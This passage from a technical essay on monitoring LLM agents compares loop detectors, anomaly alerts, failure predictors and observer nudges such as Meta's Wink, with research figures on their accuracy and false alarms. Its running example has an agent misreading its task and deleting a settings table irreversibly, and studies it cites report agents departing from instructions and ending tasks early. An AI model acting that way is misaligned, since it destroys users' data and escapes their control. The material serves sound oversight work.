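Comparing results doesn't always improve detection, because an agent polling a slow job can get the same answer many times while the job runs normally. PraisonAI's *Loop Detection*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, gives the example of a status check that returns "pending" ten times, which its detector treats as a lack of progress. PraisonAI recognises polling tools by words in their names, such as "status" or "wait", and advises developers whose agents poll for good reason to raise the thresholds or switch the detector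 off. OpenClaw lets developers mark a tool they wrote as repeatable, and the guard then skips it. This seems better, because the tool's developer knows whether waiting is normal.

### The detectors on the example run

Suppose the agent makes two calls in each step from 20 to 26, first to edit the test's setup and then to run the test.

Koda's count never rises above one, because an edit always separates two test runs. Crush's signature covers both calls in the step, and since the edits differ, the seven steps produce seven different signatures. Neither detector has fired by the time the agent moves on at step 27.

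If the agent had run the test seven times without editing anything, Koda would have sent a warning after the fifth run, at step 24, and Crush would have stopped the agent after the sixth, at step 25. Crush would have done so only if the test printed exactly the same text each time, and many test programs print how long they took, which can vary between runs.

Some stricter rules do catch the loop as it happened. Chen and colleagues' definition treats each call separately and doesn't require repeats to be consecutive, so it would flag the second test run, at step 21, if the output was identical. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, describes an optional detector in *Doom-loop detection*. The detector keeps a separate count for each tool, and using other tools in between doesn't reset it. By default it blocks at a count of three, so the harness would apparently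 refuse the third test run, at step 22. VT Code's limit on edits would produce a warning at the same step, or earlier if the agent had been editing just before.

But OpenRouter and VT Code would do the same to an agent that was fixing one error after another. In the table below, the build and the flaky test (one that sometimes fails for no evident reason) are both cases where the agent isn't going in circles. The flaky test runs six times, passing three times and failing three times in no regular order. The table assumes that the run is already more than ten steps old, that the agent polls with an ordinary shell command, and that outputs contain no timestamps. It also assumes that the agent's stated reasoning doesn't vary between repeats, which matters for OpenHands.

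| Detector | Same test 7 times, no edits | Steps 20–26 as they happened | Edit and test, errors falling | "Still building" 10 times | Flaky test run 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| koda_core | warns at 5th | silent | silent | warns at 5th, stops at 10th | warns at 5th |
| Crush | ends run at 6th | silent | silent | ends run at 6th | silent |
| OpenHands | halts at 4th | silent | silent | halts at 4th | silent |
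| OpenClaw | notes at 3rd | silent | silent | notes at 3rd | notes at 3rd |

All four detectors give the same output for the stuck agent and the one that is steadily fixing errors. Comparing results helps with the flaky test, where Crush and OpenHands correctly do nothing, but not with the slow build. Koda, Crush and OpenHands would all stop that run, and only Koda would warn the agent first.

A rule for this case could count how often the same test fails with the same error, regardless of the edits. With a threshold of three, it would fire at step 22. But people debugging software often make several sensible changes before an error goes away, and a rule can't distinguish a fourth change that is another guess from one based on what the third revealed.

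### Asking a model to judge

Distinguishing a loop from intended repetition takes some understanding of the task, so a few harnesses use a language model as a judge. Gemini CLI uses one as a second layer behind its count of identical calls. The judge's early version often mistook routine batch work for a loop, such as adding the same header to many files. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced this to several causes. The judge received the recent steps without the user's request, which would have shown that the repetition was intended. It also had no instruction to compare the calls' arguments, so it treated edits to different files as alike.

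The March 2026 fix gives the judge the original request and tells it to compare file names, line numbers and content. It also exempts repeated builds and debugging that is making progress. SandyTao520 provides tests for the new code but no false-alarm rate from before or after the fix, so we don't know how much it helped.

The same change moved the judge's first check from the 30th step to the 40th and made later checks less frequent. In the example, a check at step 30 would have come one step before the agent proposed to delete the settings table, while a check at step 40 comes nine steps after the table is gone. Waiting longer gives complex tasks more time to progress, but it misses loops that end within a few steps.

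*CANDID* (2026) supervises agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, and it calls a model to check for a loop only when its rules flag suspicious behavior. Two clicks on the same button rarely land on exactly the same spot, so the rules flag a third action of the same type near the same place within a short window. They also flag repeated scrolling or waiting, and cycles of two to four actions. The model then has to confirm that the proposed action would continue a loop without progress. The rules can be over-sensitive because the model can reject false alarms.

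### Warning, blocking and ending the run

From mildest to most forceful, a detector can tell the agent about the repetition, block the next identical call, or end the run. Many harnesses start with the mildest response. OpenClaw lets the third identical call run and attaches a note to its result that tells the model to change its approach. If the agent keeps repeating the call, OpenClaw refuses the 20th and ends the turn. PraisonAI warns at ten calls and blocks at twenty. Koda sends its feedback after five, starts counting again, and stops the agent after another five.

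The program loopkill watches a command-line agent's output for repeated lines. By default it only warns, because its makers consider killing a slow but legitimate task worse than giving an extra warning. Stopping a task by mistake may lose somebody a whole night's work. An unneeded warning usually just adds a sentence to the context, but it can still do harm. For example, an agent told to change its approach while it waits for a build might cancel a build that was about to finish.

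A long gap between the warning and the stop can also waste a lot of time, since these thresholds count calls regardless of how long each one takes. If the agent ignores OpenClaw's note after a third four-minute test, it can run sixteen more, taking 64 minutes, before the guard stops it. With two-second file reads, the same gap lasts about half a minute.

OpenRouter warns that if a call is blocked but the agent isn't later stopped, a persistent model can keep retrying the call until it reaches some other limit. OpenRouter also counts several identical calls in a single output as one, because the model hasn't yet received a result to respond to.

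OpenCode, another coding agent, instead asked the user for permission when the agent made the same call a third time. A person can often tell at a glance whether a repeated call makes sense. But the agent has to wait for the answer, and asking achieves little if the user has gone to bed or has told the harness to approve everything. According to its version 2 documentation, OpenCode no longer has this permission setting.

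Blocking repeated calls doesn't necessarily help an agent complete its task. Chen and colleagues added a blocker that refused exact duplicate calls and returned the earlier result. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71% of tasks, about the same as without the blocker, and its success rate stayed at 25%. Asking the agent to reflect on what had gone wrong whenever it got stuck didn't help either; it succeeded in 24% of tasks.

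Yu and colleagues had more success with blocking. Their main agent, Jev, is a fast decision model that scores a list of permitted actions without reasoning in words. They tested Jev alone and with each of two responses to a repeated action. The first blocked the repeat and took Jev's next-best choice. The second handed control to a language model for up to two actions, then returned it to Jev. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, and the last column averages seven language models.

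| Environment | Jev alone | Next-best action | Language model takes over briefly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 78 | 89 | 99 |
| Finding and fetching an object with a map | 39 | 62 | 99 |
| Cooking | 54 | 66 | 84 |

Simple blocking probably works better here because Jev always has a short list of valid alternatives, whereas the CodeGym agent has to come up with another call itself. Even so, the language model's help improved on blocking by nearly as much again in the household tasks, and by more than that in the other two. OpenRouter offers a similar option, in which a stronger model takes the next step and the cheaper one then resumes.

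In the cooking tasks, the language models did better when they were in control from the start, completing 94% on average. Some cooking actions can't be undone, so help that arrives after a repetition may come too late. Counting repeated calls also won't protect the settings table in the example, because a single deletion is enough to lose it.

### The case for having no detector

Some programmers think that capable models don't need loop detection. Koda's programmers wrote in code comments that Claude Code and Codex have none and "trust the model". They gave no evidence, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's documentation confirms the claim. It may also be out of date, because both companies change their harnesses often. Koda's programmers still kept the count of five in their own agent, along with a limit of 200 rounds that the user can extend.

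The argument has some merit even without the precedent. A detector that fires on good work does damage, and because better models loop less, a larger share of their alarms will be false. If an agent loops in 20% of runs, and a detector catches every loop but also fires on 2% of sound runs, about one alarm in thirteen is false. If the agent loops in only 1% of runs, two alarms in three are false. OpenClaw's older documentation recommended its detector for smaller models and left it off by default, since flagship models "rarely need" it. The Cursor user's report also fits this view, because it concerns an old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

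However, Chen and colleagues found that a strong model can start looping when its history is shortened. Of the three Gemini models they ran both with and without summaries, 3.1 Pro looped least with its full history, but summarising nearly tripled its looping rate, the largest increase of the three. Long jobs fill the context and need summaries, so a model that rarely loops in short tests may loop more often in the long jobs that people most want to leave unattended. OpenClaw's older version guarded against this by ending the run if the agent made the same call and got the same result three times just after a summary.

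Developers could instead train the model not to loop. Chen and colleagues collected cases in which an agent had repeated itself and later recovered, then trained the model to prefer the later action. For Qwen3-8B with summaries, the share of looping runs fell from 57% to 6% and the average run from 15 steps to fewer than 5, but the success rate hardly changed. Runs got shorter partly because the model gave up or finished sooner. At points where the untrained model had looped, the trained model declared the task finished 24% of the time, up from 4%. Training did raise the success rate of the larger Qwen3-32B, from 38% to 45%, which is some evidence that loops cause failures as well as accompany them.

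Several projects have settled on a simpler detector and made it harder to avoid. Koda dropped a sliding-window version that fired at three repeats. OpenClaw replaced its checks for polling and alternation with a plain count that is on by default. In Qwen Code, he-yufeng (2026) separated the exact check from the more speculative ones, so identical calls still trigger a stop when users switch off loop detection. A rule this narrow will miss the seven test runs in the example, but it would have stopped the Cursor agent within a few reads.

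## Alerts for unusual behaviour

A loop detector can only catch an agent that repeats itself. In the example run, the agent misreads the instruction once, at step 12, and proposes to delete the settings table once, at step 31. Anomaly alerts are meant to catch problems like these, which nobody described in advance. A program compares the run with normal runs and alerts a person when the difference is large enough.

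### Baseline, measure and threshold

Every anomaly alert needs a baseline (a record of normal behaviour), a measure of how far the current run departs from it, and a threshold for reporting the departure. Suppose the developer has records of a hundred earlier library upgrades, of which 95 finished within 40 minutes. Those hundred runs are the baseline, elapsed time is the measure, and 40 minutes is the threshold. If future upgrades resemble the past ones, about one good run in twenty will set off the alert. The example run takes about 37 minutes, so this alert would not go off when the agent deleted the table.

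Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a more sensitive alert, which works like this:

1. Collect healthy runs and turn each step into a list of numbers. These describe the text of the output, how certain the model was of its words, and the action taken, including how long it took and whether it failed.
2. Fit a small program to the healthy runs so that it predicts each step's numbers from the steps before.
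3. In a new run, compare each prediction with what the agent actually did. The gap, scaled so that zero is normal, is the step's surprise.
4. Keep a running score, which grows with surprise and shrinks by a fixed allowance at every step.
5. Send an alert when the score passes a threshold that only a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, ever reach.

The running score follows a rule that statisticians call a cumulative sum:

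new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + surprise − allowance)

If an allowance of 0.5 is subtracted from each step's surprise and the threshold is 4, a run whose steps each have a surprise of 1 adds 0.5 to its score per step and triggers the alert at the ninth step. None of the nine steps would look unusual alone. The drawback is that the score may stay above the threshold after passing it, so the alert can go off constantly.

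Most problems with these alerts come from the baseline. Dubey fitted a baseline to the runs of a small Qwen model and used it on a Llama model of similar size, with the same tasks and tools. The baseline raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its scores separated good runs from bad no better than chance. Fitting a new baseline to the Llama model's runs fixed most of this. A company that moves its agent to a new model may therefore have to collect healthy runs again before its alerts are useful.

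In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem with a more general baseline. They collected 21,143 successful runs, nearly all from command-line and software tasks, and converted them into a common format that records each step's type and position, what it produced and which later steps used it. They trained a model to fill in hidden parts of these records. The worse its guesses on a new run, the more unusual the run is considered. They then applied the model to customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and banking. A baseline this general leaves out which tools are normal for a particular job, such as whether a library upgrade usually involves deleting a table.

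### Unusual, forbidden and likely to fail

An anomaly alert means only that a run is unusual, though people often use "anomaly" for anything bad. If an agent breaks a rule by copying customers' addresses into a log file on every run, the copying is part of the baseline and won't trigger an alert. A run can also look ordinary but be likely to fail, because the agent nearly always gets that task wrong. And a run can be unusual because the agent found a shorter route to the right answer, which isn't a problem.

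*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rule-breaking and failure overlap. It checked 359 runs of a simulated shop's customer-service agent against five rules, one of which required refunds to go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. The agent broke at least one rule in 19 of the 94 failed runs and in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark marked as successful. A program that learns only from the final marks would treat those 21 runs as examples of good work.

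A direct check tends to beat an anomaly alert when a developer can write the rule down. Dubey compared the two on the same runs. The checks recomputed each final total from the tool results and verified whether the agent had made every call the task required. They caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 good runs, while the anomaly monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had written the checks after studying failures in those same runs, which biased that result in their favour, but on 120 fresh runs they still caught 93% of failures with no false alarms.

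Checks like these work only when someone knows the task's required steps in advance. In the example, the developer could have required a backup before any deletion, and that rule would have saved the table. The developer is less likely to have thought of writing a check for the code that reads old settings files.

### Cost, errors and straying from the task

Token use and running time are the easiest signals to compute, since the harness can total them and compare them with earlier runs of the same kind of job. But high token use doesn't necessarily mean a run is going badly. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, found that steps spent reading files or searching the web used about 12,300 tokens each, compared with 5,200 for steps that checked finished work. An agent with long documents to read will therefore use many tokens even when it works sensibly.

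A program measures the error rate by counting how many of the last few tool calls failed. If calls normally fail 10% of the time and each failure is independent, the chance of six or more failures in ten calls is about 1 in 6,800. In practice, failures cluster because one cause, such as a website going down for a minute, can produce several, so six failures in ten calls are more likely than that. The developer also has to decide whether a failing test counts as an error. If it does, the loop from step 20 to step 26 would trigger the alert, but so would many agents asked to fix failing tests.

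It is harder to measure whether an agent has strayed from its task. One method converts the request and the agent's steps into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes two attempts. The first averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run and looked for runs with unusual averages. It scored below 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards catching real anomalies and penalises false alarms, because averaging hid a single bad step among the good ones. The second compared the run with the request and scored about 0.82, but it performed poorly on runs in a different format and ignored the order of the steps.

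Neither method looks promising for the example, because the agent has misunderstood the task but is still on topic. Removing old settings code and deleting an old settings table are both close in meaning to a request about upgrading a database library and old settings files.

A language model that reads the request and the agent's steps might do better. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role. It flagged 55% of the problems and raised false alarms on 5% of the sound cases. It caught all 21 cases in which Dubey had switched the agent's goal, but only 18% of those in which Dubey had corrupted the material the agent was reading. The cumulative-sum monitor caught every corrupted case in the same set of runs. Because their weaknesses differ, the two catch more problems if either can raise an alert than if both must agree, which would suppress most of the alerts about corrupted material.

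These were sudden changes of goal. When the goal drifted slowly, all of Dubey's monitors based on step-by-step surprise missed the drift, because each step follows naturally from the one before. They would probably miss the misreading at step 12 for the same reason.

### The order of actions

Deng studied what can be learned from the order of an agent's actions without reading their content. Deng collected 347 runs over eight days in March and April 2026 from DunCrew, an agent system that runs on the user's computer. Every run used the model Qwen-3.6-plus-preview, and the tasks included software development, web searches and writing documents. A small program labelled each step as exploring (reading or searching), executing (writing a file or running a command), planning or verifying. The agent succeeded in 92.5% of runs.

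The table gives the percentage of times that each kind of step followed another.

| Current step | Next: explore | Next: execute | Next: plan | Next: verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 57.2 | 23.0 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Execute | 20.1 | 68.0 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Plan | 56.8 | 20.7 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Verify | 39.1 | 19.5 | 40.2 | 1.1 |

A table like this can serve as a baseline. The usual measure of how surprising a step is takes the logarithm of its probability, so that rarer steps score higher:

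surprise = −log₂(probability of this step after the last one)

Going from one execution step to another has a surprise score of about 0.6. Going from execution to verification scores about 5.6, making it one of the most surprising steps this agent could take. An alert built on this baseline would therefore interrupt the agent for checking its work, even though most programmers would want it to do so. All 20 runs in which the agent executed something and then verified it succeeded, although at a 92.5% success rate, 20 runs would all succeed about one time in five anyway.

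Deng instead looked for sequences of steps associated with failure. Only one three-step pattern, planning then exploring then planning again, had a significant association. Runs containing it succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the rest. But there are 64 possible three-step patterns, so one result this strong could easily occur by chance. Runs with three exploration steps in a row did slightly better than average. The share of steps spent planning was a stronger sign of failure, averaging 23.4% in failed runs and 11.9% in successful ones.

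Deng used an early batch of 92 runs to write seven warnings for the harness to deliver as nudges. One told the agent to stop and rethink after eight exploration steps in a row. Deng later raised this limit to twelve because runs with eight to twelve such steps succeeded about as often as others. Another was meant to cut off long runs, on the assumption that they were in trouble. Deng switched it off after finding that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time. Failed runs in this system averaged 7.1 steps and successful ones 8.8, so an agent still working at step 15 had already passed the point where most failures happened.

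The same assumption would have been right for SWE-agent, a coding agent. Deng also analysed 2,000 of its public runs on real software faults, and the failed runs averaged 30 steps while the successful ones averaged 16. A limit on length could be a useful signal for one agent and misleading for the other, so a developer cannot assume that a threshold from somebody else's system will suit their own.

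After Deng turned the warnings on, the success rate rose from 88.1% of 101 runs to 94.3% of 246, and average token use fell by 44%. Deng didn't assign runs at random and acknowledges that the tasks or the user's habits may have changed in the meantime. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The exploration warning reportedly fired in 146 runs, which at twelve steps each would take at least 1,752 exploration steps, but Deng counts only 1,406 in all 347 runs. Runs averaged 22.2 steps before the change and 14.0 after, which can't produce the reported overall average of 8.7. Deng may have counted steps differently in different tables. Until these discrepancies are explained, the improvement is weak evidence that the warnings work.

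At least one of the warnings fired in 193 of the 246 later runs (78%), which is too often for a warning to indicate unusual behaviour. Runs with a warning also succeeded more often than runs without one (96.4% against 86.8%), mainly because runs that failed in their first few steps ended before any warning could fire. Deng tried an actual anomaly detector on the same data, and its F1 score was only 0.17. There were just 26 failures to test it on, so the result is weak evidence about such detectors in general.

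### Predicting failure during a run

A developer with thousands of finished runs can train a program on their outcomes to predict failure directly. Huang and colleagues did this with about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks. After each step, a small neural network estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. They set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alert. The table shows results for predicting failure within eight steps, or nine for WebArena. The average lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alert, with missed failures counted as zero.

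| Benchmark | Failed runs caught | Average lead | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web tasks) | 55% | 10% | 7% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 99% | 26% | 11% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 55% | 13% | 7% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 94% | 32% | 11% |

Failed runs vary in length, but in a 37-step run, about the average for TerminalBench, a 32% lead would leave roughly twelve steps to intervene.

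Huang and colleagues also tested three anomaly detectors, all trained only on successful runs. One caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its first alert came with only 4% to 8% of the run left. The other two caught between 8% and 56% of failures. These results suggest that runs often start heading for failure well before they look odd. The comparison is a little unfair to the anomaly detectors, which worked from a record of which tools the agent had used and whether the calls succeeded, while the predictor received the full text of each step. The predictor also had an advantage because every task in the test set had appeared in its training data. Huang and colleagues say they have not measured its performance on new tasks.

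In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether a run has just gone wrong, and at which step. They looked for the decisive error, the earliest step where a correction could have turned the failure into a success. They trained a small language model to follow a run and, after every step, either let it continue or raise an alarm. The runs came from groups of agents working together on mathematics, coding and research questions. The trained model identified the exact step in about 60% of failed runs. Among the failures it detected, its estimate was off by 0.59 steps on average. It raised false alarms on 2.4% of sound runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general-purpose model tested, found the exact step almost as often (54%) but raised false alarms on 43% of sound runs.

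The 2.4% figure probably makes the model look better than it is. To get clean examples of sound runs, the researchers discarded any run with an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its stated purpose, even if the agent recovered and got the right answer. Real agents often make small mistakes and recover, and an auditor that has never been shown such a run may well raise an alarm.

Even a perfect auditor might leave little time to act. When Dubey analysed the same collection, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the error, and only 7% had nine or more steps to go. *TrajAD* (2026) deals with this by halting the run before its next step whenever a check finds an error. This saves the remaining steps but makes every false alarm more disruptive. An accurate warning may still not improve the outcome, because the agent also has to respond to it by doing something better.

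### How many alerts are real

As with loop detectors, the share of alerts worth reading depends partly on how common real problems are. Suppose one step in 500 needs a person's attention, and a detector catches 90% of those steps and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. In 10,000 steps, 20 need a person's attention, and the detector catches 18 of them. It also flags 499 of the 9,980 steps that are fine. Only 18 of its 517 alerts, about 3.5%, are real.

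If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% instead, there would be about 10 false alarms alongside the 18 real ones, and about 64% of alerts would be real. In general:

share of alerts that are real = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of steps that need a person, c is the share of those steps that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate on the other steps. Raising c from 90% to 100% would increase the share of alerts that are real only from 3.5% to 3.9%. To make even half the alerts real, the developer would have to cut f to about 0.18%.

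The 5% false-alarm rate in this example is in line with that of Dubey's judge, which caught 55% of problems and raised false alarms on 5.2% of sound cases. If those rates held for every step of a run, about one alert in fifty would be real. At two minutes per alert, a person would spend more than 17 hours reading the example's 517 alerts to find 18 problems, compared with under an hour for the better detector's 28 alerts.

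It also matters whether a false-alarm rate applies to steps or to whole runs. If errors are independent, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate per step has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in a 60-step run, and a detector with a 0.1% rate has about a 6% chance. The 2.4% that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report is a rate per run, so it is far stricter than 2.4% per step would be.

### Stakes and reversibility

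Whether a low share of real alerts is acceptable depends on how much damage the agent can do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report by authors from companies, universities and civil society, recommends more monitoring when the stakes are higher, the agent's actions are harder to undo, and its design gives it more freedom. The stakes are high when an agent handles financial data or changes critical code, and low when it drafts a website or schedules a meeting. Payments, deletions and sent messages are irreversible, while work in a test environment can usually be undone. An agent has more freedom if, for example, it chooses its own tools and keeps a memory between sessions. Because no single control catches everything, the report recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps.

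The report doesn't say where to set a threshold, but a simple calculation gives a starting point. If a check always prevents the harm, it is worth making when:

chance that something is wrong > cost of checking ÷ cost of the harm

Suppose checking an alert takes two minutes. If rebuilding the deleted settings table would take 40 hours, the check is worthwhile even if only one such alert in 1,200 is real. For a mistake that takes ten minutes to fix, the check is worthwhile only if at least one alert in five is real. The detector whose alerts were real 3.5% of the time would be well worth having for deletions but a nuisance for everything else. One agent can reasonably have both thresholds, with the harness selecting one based on the type of action.

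All of this requires records, because without them there is nothing to build a baseline from. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that often nobody has them, and that regulators and safety experts assume a monitoring infrastructure that doesn't yet exist in mature form. A later report from Partnership on AI, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the frameworks companies use to build agents don't consistently produce the records that monitoring needs.

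### Getting an alert to a person

An alert also interrupts whoever receives it, and interruptions can be dangerous. The computer scientist Daniel McFarlane gave the example of an airline crew preparing to leave Detroit. A message from air traffic control interrupted their preflight checklist, they never went back to it, and they crashed after taking off with the wing flaps in the wrong position.

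McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes an operator who steers a drone while eight software agents watch for relevant news. The agents could deliver their alerts in four ways:

- Immediate: the alert makes the operator drop everything and respond.
- Negotiated: the agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides when, or whether, to deal with it.
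- Mediated: a go-between, such as a digital assistant, judges when to let the alert through.
- Scheduled: alerts arrive only at set times, for instance every 15 minutes.

McFarlane tested all four methods of interruption on 36 people, who played a game of rescuing falling figures while a matching puzzle interrupted them 80 times in four and a half minutes. Negotiated interruption gave the best results overall. People finished the puzzles slightly sooner with immediate interruption, so McFarlane recommends it only where small differences in timing are critical. The task was artificial and the interruptions were far more frequent than most developers would tolerate, but the trade-off between overall performance and speed of response seems likely to hold for agent alerts too.

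For most alerts about a coding agent, a mark next to the run's name is enough, and the developer can open it at a convenient moment. An alert that the agent is about to take an irreversible action has to be immediate. A scheduled summary suits slow trends such as rising costs, but it can easily come too late for anything else. At ten seconds a step, an agent takes 90 steps in 15 minutes. In the example run, the seven four-minute tests last long enough for at least one summary to arrive while the agent is stuck. But the agent deletes the table within a minute of moving on, and the next summary might be many minutes away.

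A go-between, such as a language model, could sort urgent alerts from the rest, but McFarlane notes that somebody then has to supervise it. If it wrongly holds back the alert about the table, the developer won't know there is a decision to make.

Hospitals have long experience with alerts that are too frequent. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may be overloaded by their work and by the effort of telling useful alerts from useless ones, or they may become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. Someone supervising agents could easily face both, particularly if the same slow build triggers the same warning every afternoon.

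Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms from patient monitors in three Swedish emergency departments. The two larger departments averaged one alarm every 30 seconds. Staff typically took 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. When there were 60 more alarms an hour, they took about half a second longer to confirm high-severity alarms and about 12 seconds longer to confirm low-severity ones. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the most serious alarms by letting the others wait, which they could do only because the monitors labelled alarms by severity.

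## Automatic nudges from an observing model, and when they do harm

An alert takes up a person's attention even when it is correct. A nudge goes straight to the agent, so it works when nobody is available to read an alert, but nobody checks the advice first. Meta tried nudges on thousands of its developers' sessions and found that agents usually stopped misbehaving afterwards. But *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that an observer which predicted failure very accurately cut one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

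### How Wink works

Meta's system, Wink, supervises a coding agent that developers use inside their editor. Nanda and colleagues describe it roughly like this:

1. At fixed intervals, the harness starts the observer and gives it the trajectory so far, along with a list of known misbehaviours. In one test the interval was five steps.
2. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
3. The observer decides whether the trajectory shows a misbehaviour and names the kind.
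4. If it finds one, it writes guidance in plain text, usually a list of things to do and not to do, based on stored instructions for that kind of misbehaviour.
5. After each of the agent's actions, the harness checks whether the observer has finished. If there is guidance, the harness adds it to the context, marked as a reminder from the system.

The list of misbehaviours covers departures from the user's instructions, unproductive reasoning (mainly loops), and repeated failures to call a tool properly. In one case, a developer asked for a code review with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent began gathering the changes and reading the code without the tool. After a nudge naming the tool and the mode, the agent used them.

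In the example run, the first check to cover the misreading at step 12 would come after step 15. If that check took 30 seconds and caught the misreading, the observer's advice to restore the code that reads the old settings files would arrive around step 18, before the first failing test. If the observer detected only the repeated tests, it would do so in the check after step 25. That check would finish while the last test was running, so the nudge would arrive just before the agent marked the test as out of date.

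Wink's classifiers found at least one misbehaviour in 29% of about 42,800 trajectories from Meta's agents. They flagged tool-call failures in 14% of trajectories and unrequested changes in 7%, in addition to loops and failures to follow instructions. Failures to follow instructions fell from 18.7% to 13.2% of trajectories when the newer Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5, but loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%.

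### What "recovered" means

Nanda and colleagues ran Wink on half of the live traffic for 15 days. They then had a language model judge whether the agent recovered in each of 10,554 trajectories with at least one nudge.

| Misbehaviour | Recovered after one nudge | Recovered with several nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems, mainly loops | 94% | 74% |
| Tool-call failures | 92% | 88% |
| Departures from instructions | 88% | 79% |
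| All | 91% | 79% |

The judge read the 15 steps after the nudge and counted the agent as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress. An agent that stops rereading a file and goes on to write code counts as recovered even if the code is wrong, so the figures don't show how many tasks succeeded.

This definition also counts some nudges that didn't help. If the observer raises a false alarm about a loop, the agent will probably not loop afterwards either, so the judge may record a recovery. Nanda and colleagues also noticed that agents sometimes corrected themselves before a delayed nudge arrived. When they checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, about 86% of its "recovered" verdicts were right. If that rate holds for the rest, the judge correctly identified recovery in about 78% of the trajectories with one nudge, though it may have missed other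 recoveries.

In a separate test, the observer ran silently on part of the traffic and flagged a misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks. Where the harness delivered the nudges, it flagged one in 15.1%, a reduction of just under a fifth. This is far less than 91%, partly because a nudge can't prevent the misbehaviour that triggers it. The reduction is also less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the statistical test treated every check as independent even though each trajectory supplied about five.

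The 15-day comparison gives the best evidence that Wink is useful. With Wink on, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session and sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Running time fell by 4.3%, but this may have been due to chance. Since these averages include the many sessions that needed no nudge, the effect on sessions that did need one was probably larger. However, lower token use could also mean that agents gave up early, and the study didn't report whether engineers got more finished work or better code.

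Four members of the team also sorted a sample of trajectories by hand to find out why some agents had not recovered. In 37% of these cases the agent ignored the advice, and in 22% it ended the task too early. A fault in the editor or a tool caused 19%. The rest were split equally between difficult merge conflicts, where the agent had to combine incompatible versions of the code, and cases where the agent misjudged its own state.

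### Weighing rescued runs against spoiled ones

To find out whether nudges help agents complete tasks, somebody has to run the same tasks with and without them. Vasudev and colleagues did this and summarised the results with three numbers:

- p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention.
- r, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that succeed with intervention.
- d, the disruption rate, is the share of the original successes that fail with intervention.

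Interventions rescue a share r of the failing tasks, which is p·r of all tasks. They spoil a share d of the successful ones, which is (1 − p)·d of all tasks. So:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p·(r + d) > d, so intervention helps only if:

p > d ÷ (r + d)

Vasudev and colleagues tried this in a pilot with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent operates by text. Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time on its own. Interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes. The threshold is 0.56 ÷ 0.68, or 82%, and since the failure rate is higher than that, the formula predicts a gain:

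0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

That is about 4.5 percentage points. An intervention was nearly five times as likely to spoil a good run as to rescue a bad one, but very few of the runs were good.

The estimate of d is uncertain for the same reason. The percentages are consistent with 150 runs and only 16 successes, nine of which were spoiled by interventions. With so few successes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best form of intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%, which was an improvement, as the pilot predicted, but a smaller one.

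The formula always matches the runs that supplied its numbers, because it only counts their outcomes, but it can be wrong about new tasks. Vasudev and colleagues pooled the results for the model GLM-4.7 on two sets of questions and got an r of 25% and a d of 15%. On the harder set, GAIA, the agent failed 66% of the time without help. With these rates, the formula predicts an 11-point gain from intervening, but every form of intervention made the agent at least 3 points worse. A developer therefore needs rates from the same kind of task. The pooled counts are also doubtful, because for the model MiniMax-M2.1 they show almost as many rescues as disruptions, which doesn't fit the large losses in the main results.

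Luck also inflates both rates, because on some tasks, such as METR's mixed tasks, the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Suppose an agent always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. If it runs every task twice without intervention, the second run will appear to rescue one failure in six and spoil one success in six. The two effects cancel in the total, so the overall change in success is still a fair measure, but an r of 12% doesn't by itself show that the interventions rescued any runs.

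### How an accurate critic made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues' observer, which they call a critic, was a small language model trained to predict from each step whether a run would fail. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, which means that if you picked one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic would give the step from the failing run the higher risk score 94% of the time.

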